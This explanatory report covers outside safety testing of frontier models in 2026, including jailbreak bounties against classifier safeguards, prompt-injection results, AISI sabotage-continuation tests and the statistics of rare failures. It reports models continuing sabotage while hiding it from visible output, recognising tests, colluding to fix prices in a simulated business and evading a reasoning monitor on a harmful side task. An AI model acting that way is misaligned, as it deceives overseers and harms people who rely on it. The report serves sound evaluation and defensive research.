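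In a second test, AISI had another model produce the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including its reasoning. AISI cut the record off at various points and gave it to the tested model as if it were the tested model's own history. A well-behaved model should notice the sabotage and correct it.

| Model | Share of cases in which it continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 12% |
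| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more likely than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to hide what it was doing. In 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about sabotage, it reasoned privately about sabotage but presented the work as harmless in its visible output. The other two models did this in 5–8% of such cases. AISI does not know why the gap is so large.

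How much this matters depends on how often a model would take over work that someone else had begun to sabotage. That could happen when several models share a project, but AISI accepts that its scenarios may never occur in practice. AISI also doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. Anthropic said it was disappointed by the result but considered it a fairly narrow weakness.

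AISI is equally cautious about its reassuring findings. When it asked Mythos Preview to tell its test scenarios from records of real use, the model was right 78% of the time, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. AISI also tested only a limited number of situations. It found no spontaneous sabotage in them, but a model that sabotaged very rarely, or only when confident of not getting caught, could have produced the same result.

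### What Anthropic admitted about its own tests

Anthropic was unusually open about the fact that many of its tests were now too easy for the model. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, on every attempt. It also beat the top human thresholds on all of the automated research tasks that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models could not greatly speed up AI development. Testers can take some reassurance about a model's limits from the tasks it fails, but they can't tell where those limits are if it passes every task. AISI had the same problem when Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite every time, even on a tight token budget.

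Anthropic had to rely on judgement to decide whether Mythos Preview could replace its researchers. It drew mainly on one official's view of how staff were using the model, supported by a survey of 18 people. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement, because it came from the company's own daily work rather than from a benchmark they could rerun.

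The company also found mistakes late in the process that it said had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of placing too much trust in monitors that read the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes one of them, a technical error that let the software that assigns rewards see the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic tries not to reward or punish a model for what it writes there, because the model could then learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the final model.

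This error is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the gap that AISI found between reasoning and output, because the same error affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which showed a much smaller gap.

Anthropic estimated that the overall risk from Mythos Preview acting against its instructions was "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered the model its best-behaved so far. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people tend to give it harder work and watch it less.

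### Was the alarm overstated?

Some commentators suspected that the alarm was marketing. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected the claims were "overhyped", since outsiders could not evaluate the model and didn't know what part people had played in finding the flaws. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had helped to spread the alarm, but in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put the chance that it was exaggerated at 50%. The blogger thezvi took a middle position in *Claude Mythos #3*, arguing that Mythos Preview was roughly what one would expect from a larger model given the time that had passed, but that it had still crossed a worrying threshold in cybersecurity.

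Epoch AI, a research group that had tested the model before release, reviewed the public evidence in June. It separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them, which Anthropic's announcement had presented together.

The evidence of a jump in exploitation is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Part of the evidence came from two harder benchmarks that academic researchers released after the announcement. On one, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the targeted browser engine for 21 of 41 known flaws. Only one other model on the leaderboard gained full control for any flaw, and it did so for two, with the help of a proprietary scaffold.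 Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

Epoch AI found much less support for a jump in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had just paid for an enormous amount of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that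 it was better than the earlier tools, but curl may have few flaws left to find after so much searching.

Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious. These are less dramatic than a leap in finding flaws, but they matter because people have to check whatever the model reports.

The sceptics were partly right. Anthropic's evidence did not show that the model was far better than its predecessors at finding flaws for the same money, and nobody had published a test of it against an actively defended network. The claim that the model could turn flaws into working attacks is well supported, including by tests that Anthropic did not design. This ability had worried Anthropic's testers most, and Epoch AI expects that wide access to it would force software makers to patch flaws much faster.

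### What testers would look for next

AISI planned new ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time, since its undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. Anthropic began building more tests that run inside the coding tools its staff use, where the long sessions that had caused trouble take place. Testers of cyber ability had reason to ask for complete attacks instead of isolated flaws, and to confirm that the checkpoint they tested matched the version customers would get.

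Safeguards were the biggest open problem. Anthropic had vetted Glasswing's partners and did not want to hinder their legitimate defensive work, so it monitored their cyber requests for misuse but did not block any. The restricted release therefore provided almost no evidence about whether classifiers could keep a determined attacker from using a model this capable. For a public release, Anthropic planned to block clearly malicious requests and most of the riskier requests that defenders also make, such as those for writing exploits. It intended to try the new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

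## June 2026: how outsiders tested its successor, Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. The safety of the public release therefore depended on the safeguards around Fable 5.

In April, Anthropic planned to try blocking cyber requests on an Opus model first. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had cyber safeguards, but these were fairly weak. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to make a model complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of them against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, but only 5% against Fable 5. This was an in-house test with mostly simple tasks, so Anthropic also needed to know how the new safeguards would hold up against skilled outsiders.

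### One model, two versions to test

Fable 5's new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). When they block a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up the same fallback. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that under 5% of sessions involved any fallback. The company had made the classifiers broad so that it could launch sooner, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

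Because Opus 4.8 takes over, the classifiers restrict access to the stronger model's extra ability. For some attacks, the difference between the two models is large. In the latest version of Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote a complete working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%.

Testers who wanted to measure the model's ability had to use Mythos 5. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, the benchmark of known browser flaws, on Fable 5, the classifiers intervened in 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, although nobody was trying to evade them. A score from those runs would mostly reflect the classifiers. Testers who wanted to know what a member of the public could extract needed Fable 5 with all its safeguards on, or a close equivalent.

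### The attacks on the cyber safeguards

Anthropic wrote a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware or taking over a target system. Some took a few steps and others a long session. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do all of them, so a failure by Fable 5 would suggest that its safeguards had stopped it. The tasks therefore show whether the safeguards fail, but not whether a jailbroken Fable 5 would keep the extra skill that made Anthropic worry about it.

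Anthropic wanted the classifiers to hold out against top experts for several days, and promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. It explained in its launch announcement that a jailbreak should be slow and costly enough for Anthropic to notice it before anyone uses it at scale. For the same purpose, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. The outside testers' published results cover how hard the classifiers were to get past, but not how quickly Anthropic would notice a successful attacker.

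Anthropic gave some of its tasks to outside firms, including Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE, and ran two bounties with Gray Swan. UK AISI and a partner that Anthropic does not name tested as they saw fit.

| Tester | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, sometimes several steps of a longer attack; no reliable completion of long tasks |
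| Gray Swan, public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Gray Swan, private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more seeking a universal jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; some single answers; no universal jailbreak |
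| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware built |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Not stated | Uneven blocking of borderline requests; no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

### Why the verdicts differ

The unnamed partner and UK AISI both tried to get Fable 5 to answer single harmful requests, and they got nearly opposite results against the same final safeguards. The partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its requests, with or without the 30 public jailbreaks, and called the safeguards the most robust it had tested. AISI's red-teamers had a working jailbreak within hours. The most likely explanation is that AISI developed its own attack, while the partner's published result rests on attacks that Anthropic could also have studied.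 Anthropic had trained the classifiers on imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, so well-known ones were probably the easiest to stop. The partner's result is therefore good evidence that the safeguards stop an amateur who copies a jailbreak from the internet, but much weaker evidence that they stop an expert.

Skill also seems to have mattered more than hours. The public bounty took far more time than AISI's test and produced two successes, both on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. If Anthropic's rough estimate of 1,000 hours is right, the average attempt took about 36 seconds, so many can't have been the patient, adaptive attacks that professionals carry out. The two tests also defined success differently. Bounty participants had to complete a whole task, so AISI's early success with single questions would probably not have won a prize.

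Anthropic acknowledges that the bounty's rules also limited participants. They could write the system prompt and use other tools and models, as long as the tested model did the important thinking. But they had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind and had up to 400 turns. AISI combined manual and automated methods and had cybersecurity experts probing alongside its red-teamers.

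Anthropic also cautions that about 98% of the bounty submissions targeted Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Both models had the same second-stage classifier, but the first-stage detector reads a model's internal activity, so it has to be trained separately for each model. Anthropic trained the two models' detectors on the same data and believes the two systems are similar, though not identical. An attack that fails on one might work on the other, and nobody has published a test of how often that happens. Few people attacked Fable 5 in the private bounty because Anthropic required participants to pass verification and the competition was short. It was also so hard that Anthropic switched to paying participants by the hour to keep them interested.

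The launch announcement is less clear about which model was tested. It describes over 1,000 hours of outside testing of "our classifiers" without mentioning that nearly all of the attempts were against a different model. It also reports no successful jailbreaks of the production system on complex, realistic tasks. However, Trajectory Labs had got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox, which is a substantial task. The announcement is consistent with that result only if "production system" excludes the protected Opus 4.8.

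Trajectory Labs' result is perhaps the most informative in the table because it includes the time spent adapting an attack. The firm already had an attack that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards, and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. This suggests that Anthropic's changes had made the attack harder. The five days understate the total effort because they leave out the time spent on the original attack. The jailbreak did not work on other tasks, and the firm's separate search for a universal jailbreak produced only some single answers and limited progress on longer work. AISI similarly found that the classifiers let answers through but were much better at stopping a long attack.

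Whether the safeguards met Anthropic's own standard depends on whether they had to hold for single questions or only for long tasks. Experts got answers to single questions in hours, well short of several days, but the safeguards still mostly held on long tasks when AISI's interim results were due. Anthropic cares more about long tasks, with some reason, because a serious cyberattack takes many steps and an attacker who has to get past the classifier at each one will be slow. However, a skilled attacker doing the rest of the work without the model could still use single answers to get past a step where they were stuck.

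AISI was still testing on release day and changing its attack in ways it thought might make the attack work on long tasks. It warned that the time it took did not show how Fable 5 compared with other models, because the testing window had been compressed and it had needed to adapt its methods to long sessions. Anthropic released the model anyway, and wrote in the announcement that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak on long tasks "so far" and that AISI had made progress towards one.

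A shorter version of this claim soon circulated. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the models before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. The system card accounts for roughly 1,000 hours of bounty work and a few weeks of testing by others. It does not identify a US government tester of the safeguards, although the unnamed partner could be one. The shorter claim also omits the words "on long tasks". AISI's first jailbreak worked on single questions about both finding and exploiting flaws, so some people would call it universal.

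### What UK AISI found with the safeguards off

AISI also tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 as an attacker, using its expert-level hacking challenges and three cyber ranges. On the challenges, Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5. It took over The Last Ones, a 32-step corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, the same number as the later Mythos Preview checkpoint. It never finished Cooling Tower, an industrial range that Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and reached two of the seven milestones that involve industrial equipment.

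The third range, Doing Life, was new. It resembles The Last Ones but adds some basic defences. Every machine runs antivirus software, old protocols are switched off, and traffic has to be signed so that an attacker can't alter it on the way. No model has finished it. Mythos 5 got to step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, though Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average. This range partly addresses the main objection to the spring tests, that the targets had almost no protection. But there were still no defenders to act on the alarms it recorded, and the model again started inside the network with an objective already set.

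AISI concluded that Mythos 5, like Mythos Preview, could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them. The launch announcement made a stronger claim, that Mythos 5 has "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world". In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 completed more Firefox exploits than Mythos Preview (88.4% of trials against 70.8%) and reached a mean of 10.75 of ExploitBench's 16 milestones against 9.90. These tests mostly measure exploit writing, while AISI's ranges measure whether a model can work its way through a network, so Mythos 5 may have improved at the first and not the second. AISI also tested early checkpoints, which may have lowered its results for Mythos 5, as they did for Mythos Preview in April.

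### The biology and chemistry panels

Automated tests are less useful in biology, because what matters is how much a model helps a person and nobody can safely build the result to check it. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on panels of people. Most of them used an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint. Anthropic expected it to be about as capable as the final model but did not compare the two directly.

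Internal and external experts first tested the model on biological and chemical weapons scenarios. The external biology panel, from the consulting firm Deloitte, found the model more capable overall than Mythos Preview, with more realistic plans and better self-criticism. Chemistry experts rated its help at or near the level of a specialist in a few areas. The card does not give the number of experts on these panels.

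Two trials then looked at groups with less specialised knowledge. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model helped moderately overall and gave its users a significant advantage over the internet-only group, but it provides no scores. In the biology trial, five teams each combined a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most stages. Reviewers stress-tested the five plans and found critical gaps in all of them. Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model, so the trial shows where the plans failed more clearly than how much the model contributed.

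The strongest warning came from an exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each teamed up with a language-model expert for 16 hours, using the final version of Mythos 5. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

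Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. That may well be right, but six teams is a very small sample. If the two groups had been equally good, the non-specialists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. More importantly, no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. The graders also estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

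The experts had fairly consistent complaints. The model had good knowledge of the published literature and combined it usefully, but it rarely produced original ideas. It proposed overcomplicated and overly optimistic plans, gave different estimates of the same quantity in different sessions, and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. It also carried out requests in which it had already identified flaws. Anthropic thinks better prompting and tools could reduce some of these faults, especially the invented figures.

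This evidence shaped the release. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for models that could replace the world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". In response, it sends most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. The system card reports no set of outside attacks on these new biology classifiers comparable to the cyber tests. Readers therefore know more about how well Fable 5's protection works in cybersecurity, where Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of its two risk tiers, than in biology, where it was close to the threshold.

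### Sabotage, price-fixing and hidden instructions

Outsiders also tested how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. (METR separately examined whether it could automate AI research.) In AISI's tests, a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 never began to sabotage AI safety research and partly refused such work in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of Mythos Preview. But when AISI gave it a history in which sabotage was already under way, it actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

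The gap may come partly from the checkpoints tested. AISI compared an unfinished version of Mythos 5 with the released versions of the other models. In the spring, it had measured 12% and then 7% for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. When it reran the test on the released version with revised methods, it measured 2%. The finished Mythos 5 might also have scored lower, but Anthropic published no such rerun. Anthropic considered the result not actively dangerous, since a real user would seldom put a false history into the model's record. AISI was less sure, because a model might drift into misconduct in small steps, or one misbehaving copy might pass its work to another.

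AISI used a new method, which relied on access to the model's log-probabilities, to make its scenarios more realistic. With this method, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test in the scenarios without a sabotage history. But when AISI showed it pairs of real and synthetic records and asked which was real, Mythos 5 answered correctly 84% of the time, more often than any earlier model. The method thus eliminated the remarks about testing but did little to reduce the model's ability to tell real records from synthetic ones, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

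Andon Labs ran Fable 5 in a simulated vending-machine business, with instructions saying that only the most profitable competitor would stay in operation. No classifier fired, so this was in effect a test of the underlying model. Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to start fixing prices. It sent its competitors about six times as many messages as Opus 4.8 did, but even after adjusting for that, it colluded more than twice as often. In its reasoning, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" shortly before going ahead. It also noted that the customers were only part of a simulation, so it is hard to predict how it would treat real ones. It did refuse to commit insurance fraud under pressure.

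Prompt injection is a different danger, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for a user. Gray Swan tested Mythos 5 with attacks that had already worked on several models. An attacker given 100 tries had a 4.8% chance of success, the best result Anthropic had seen on that benchmark. The results were much worse in Anthropic's own test of browser use, where attacks from professional red-teamers succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and 6.5% with the safeguards then in use. A further update, which Anthropic planned to roll out, brought the rate to zero on the same 129 scenarios. But the update was a response to those attacks, and as with the jailbreaks, good results against known attacks were little evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

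### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

A month after Fable 5, OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a similar group of testers, so it can be used to check whether Anthropic's experience was unusual.

Without its safeguards, Sol was about as good at attacking AISI's networks as Mythos 5. It completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts and reached step 21 of Doing Life in 3 of 10. Irregular, a security firm, set it 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. It solved 19, none of them at the hardest level. SecureBio tested it with the biological filters off and concluded that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience, although the model's judgement was limited.

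Four private organisations began attacking Sol's safeguards on June 3, ahead of its July 9 release. Their interface behaved like the product but also showed the classifiers' labels in real time and the written reasoning of the model that decides what to block. Before launch, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they reported. AISI had the same information plus the exact wording of the policy. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking skill intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

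AISI had not reliably got Fable 5 through a long attack, which may mean it was better protected than OpenAI's system. Fable 5's classifiers block even many legitimate security tasks, while OpenAI lets ordinary users do a good deal of defensive work, which probably leaves more room for disguised requests. But AISI had several rounds with OpenAI's system and detailed feedback on each attempt, whereas it had only a few days with Fable 5 and an unfamiliar kind of test. Anthropic does not describe how much of the classifiers' workings AISI could see. AISI warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with its tests of other safeguards.

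The companies also define a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic requires it to unblock most or all cyber tasks. OpenAI sets a lower bar at first, requiring forbidden output on multiple examples, and then tries the attack on longer tasks. AISI's first jailbreak of Fable 5 would quite possibly have met OpenAI's lower bar. "No universal jailbreak" therefore means different things in the two companies' reports.

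Skilled people proved valuable in both cases. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded 10% of the time on a hacking benchmark before further fixes, and 0% afterwards. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round. With Fable 5, it had similarly got further in days than the public bounty had in about 1,000 hours.

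Sol did better than Mythos 5 on sabotage. It continued sabotage that was already under way in about 1% of AISI's cases, though in 76% of those it mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its visible output. Apollo Research found no sign that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier OpenAI models. Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI notes that Sol could be either noticing tests less often or mentioning them less often, and AISI's work on Mythos 5 gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

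### Google's Gemini models

The public record of outside tests is harder to compare for Google's models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) found that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for cyber, weapons, autonomy and societal risks, with black-box access at most. Google had not named them. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, the blogger thezvi complained that the testers were again anonymous, so nobody could ask them to confirm Google's account.

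In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research and two security companies, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. That partly answers the complaint, because named testers can contradict the company. But readers could only make sense of the disagreements over Fable 5 once they knew which version each tester had attacked, for how long and with what result, and a list of names doesn't include that information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers much the same dangers as its competitors' reports (weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research). It also covers harmful manipulation and includes an exploratory look at misalignment.

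The model card for a later release, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, mentions stronger safeguards and continuing work on jailbreak resistance, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's limitations. By contrast, there is a figure for how long a capable firm needed to get one attack past Fable 5's safeguards.

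## What those tests could not rule out

The private bounty on Fable 5 gave the clearest result of the June tests, with no jailbreak in 2,000 submissions. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Kaur's formula for a clean run of test prompts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% on the success rate. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts this bound at about 3/*n* when all *n* attempts fail.

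The bounty's result is just about compatible with a success rate of 0.15% per attempt. At that rate, a second bounty of the same size, with another 2,000 attempts, would have about a 95% chance of breaking the system at least once.

The result is also weak evidence about whether Fable 5 was better protected than Opus 4.8, the model that stood in for it. In the public bounty, two of roughly 100,000 attempts on the protected Opus 4.8 succeeded, or about one in 50,000. If Fable 5 were as easy to break, there would be a 96% chance that 2,000 attempts would all fail.

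Even the 0.15% bound holds only if the attempts were independent. Fifty variations on one idea test little more than that idea. If the 2,000 submissions came from 40 people, and each person's attempts either all succeeded or all failed, the effective sample size would be 40 and the upper bound would rise to about 7%. Anthropic does not report how many people took part.

The bound also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers. AISI found a jailbreak within hours, but it worked only on single questions, so it doesn't strictly contradict the bound. But Trajectory Labs had to complete whole tasks, as the bounty participants did, and it completed a harder one than either of the two completed in the public bounty. The safeguards have to stop the few people who can do much better than the rest, and an average over everyone who tried hides how well those few can do.

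### Getting more out of failures

A count of failures also leaves out useful information. A language model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a prompt that doesn't work once may still work one time in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast model failures that testers have not yet seen.

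They first measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect in a much larger set of prompts. Extreme value theory, which describes how the largest members of a sample behave, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

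For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method relies on the assumption that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The best of 10,000 prompts should then work about one time in 460, and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60. A tester who had seen only failures could warn that someone with 100,000 similar prompts would probably find one that works after a few dozen repeats.

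Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

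The forecasts depend on only ten measurements, so a different set of test prompts can change them a lot. The method also needs either the model's log-probabilities or very many repeats of each prompt, and bounty participants, who had no API access, could get neither. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model.

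### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied attackers who had plenty of computing power and chose and tuned an attack for each defence. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had been reported to let almost no attacks through, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

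One defence trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. Its developers had reported that 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but a search for attacks tailored to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. The team that ran this search also tested four filters that screen a model's inputs. Three failed against more than 90% of attacks and the fourth against 71%. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

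More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in an online contest. In the scenarios used to compare them with the team's automated search, they collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. A developer whose automated attacks all fail therefore still has good reason to hire human testers.

The unnamed partner that tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 ran the kind of fixed test that most of these defences had passed.

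However, the filters in the study were mostly small models, and the automated attacks could use the filters' confidence scores, which ordinary customers don't see. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much work that would take. Anthropic only claimed that breaking Fable 5's safeguards would be slow and expensive. The study is strong evidence against any claim that a classifier can't be beaten, but it doesn't show how many days a good one would delay an attacker.

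### When the model outgrows the test

Capability evaluations have a different problem with unusually strong models, because testers run out of tasks that the model fails. This had already happened with Mythos Preview in the spring. METR ran a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's ability without building more hard tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests.

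METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The weaknesses METR saw make that conclusion reasonable. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. But METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic, and it said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

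Anthropic had the same difficulty in-house. Mythos 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of its automated research tasks. The exception was writing a compiler, where the model passed 85.3% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic no longer uses these tasks to argue that a model is below its risk threshold. It relies mainly on how the model performs in its staff's daily work, along with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the index (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4) and the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, so there was no sign of a second jump. Even when the index shows that progress is on trend, a model could still have a particular dangerous ability.

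### When the tester is weaker than the model

Testers may also become less capable than the model they attack. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using AI models as both attackers and targets. They removed the safety training from 22 models and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets in all. The attackers used four methods that imitate human red-teamers and had up to 25 tries at each of 50 forbidden requests.

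The team measured general ability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in academic subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and their success fell sharply once the target outscored them. The team defines the capability gap as δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The logit of the success rate is roughly a straight line, *k*δ + *b*. The median values across most targets were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

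For their forecast, Panfilov and colleagues treat a human red-teamer as an attacker who would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Target's exam score | Share of forbidden requests that the human gets answered |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% (equal to the human) | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The exact numbers are unreliable. An exam score is a crude measure of skill at manipulating a model, and attackers' success was most closely related to their scores on the social-science parts. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them. The four methods also poorly capture how people apply what they learn from one success to the next target.

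AISI's progress against GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 suggests that the best human experts were not yet outmatched in mid-2026. But AISI also used automated tools, and in both cases much of its task was getting past separate classifiers, which the formula doesn't describe.

If the trend holds, then when human testers fail to find an attack, that will become weaker evidence of safety as models improve, because real attackers can use strong models to search. Existing safeguards may also become easier to break. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

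Anthropic's automated attacker was built on Opus 4.7, so a weaker model was testing a stronger one. It did far worse against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8. The new classifiers probably explain most of that drop, but the target's greater capability could explain some of it.

### Dangers nobody thought to test

Testers can only look for dangers that someone has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and surrounding software. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

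For the cyber tests of Fable 5, Anthropic chose attack tasks that older models could usually complete, so the tests contained nothing that only the new model could do. If Mythos 5 had made a new kind of attack possible, the tests would not have included it, and the classifiers might not have recognised it.

### Scores that come out too low

Even a well-chosen task can understate what a model can do if testers stop at the first result. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) describes a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Mythos 5 almost never managed it when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the side task there. Anthropic then used an automated search to find better instructions, which raised the success rate to 9.2%. When the monitor could not see the reasoning,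 the rate was 14.4%.

A model sometimes scores below its ability because it stops early. In a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 achieved an average speedup of 33 times, compared with 51 for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 usually stopped on its own after one round of improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

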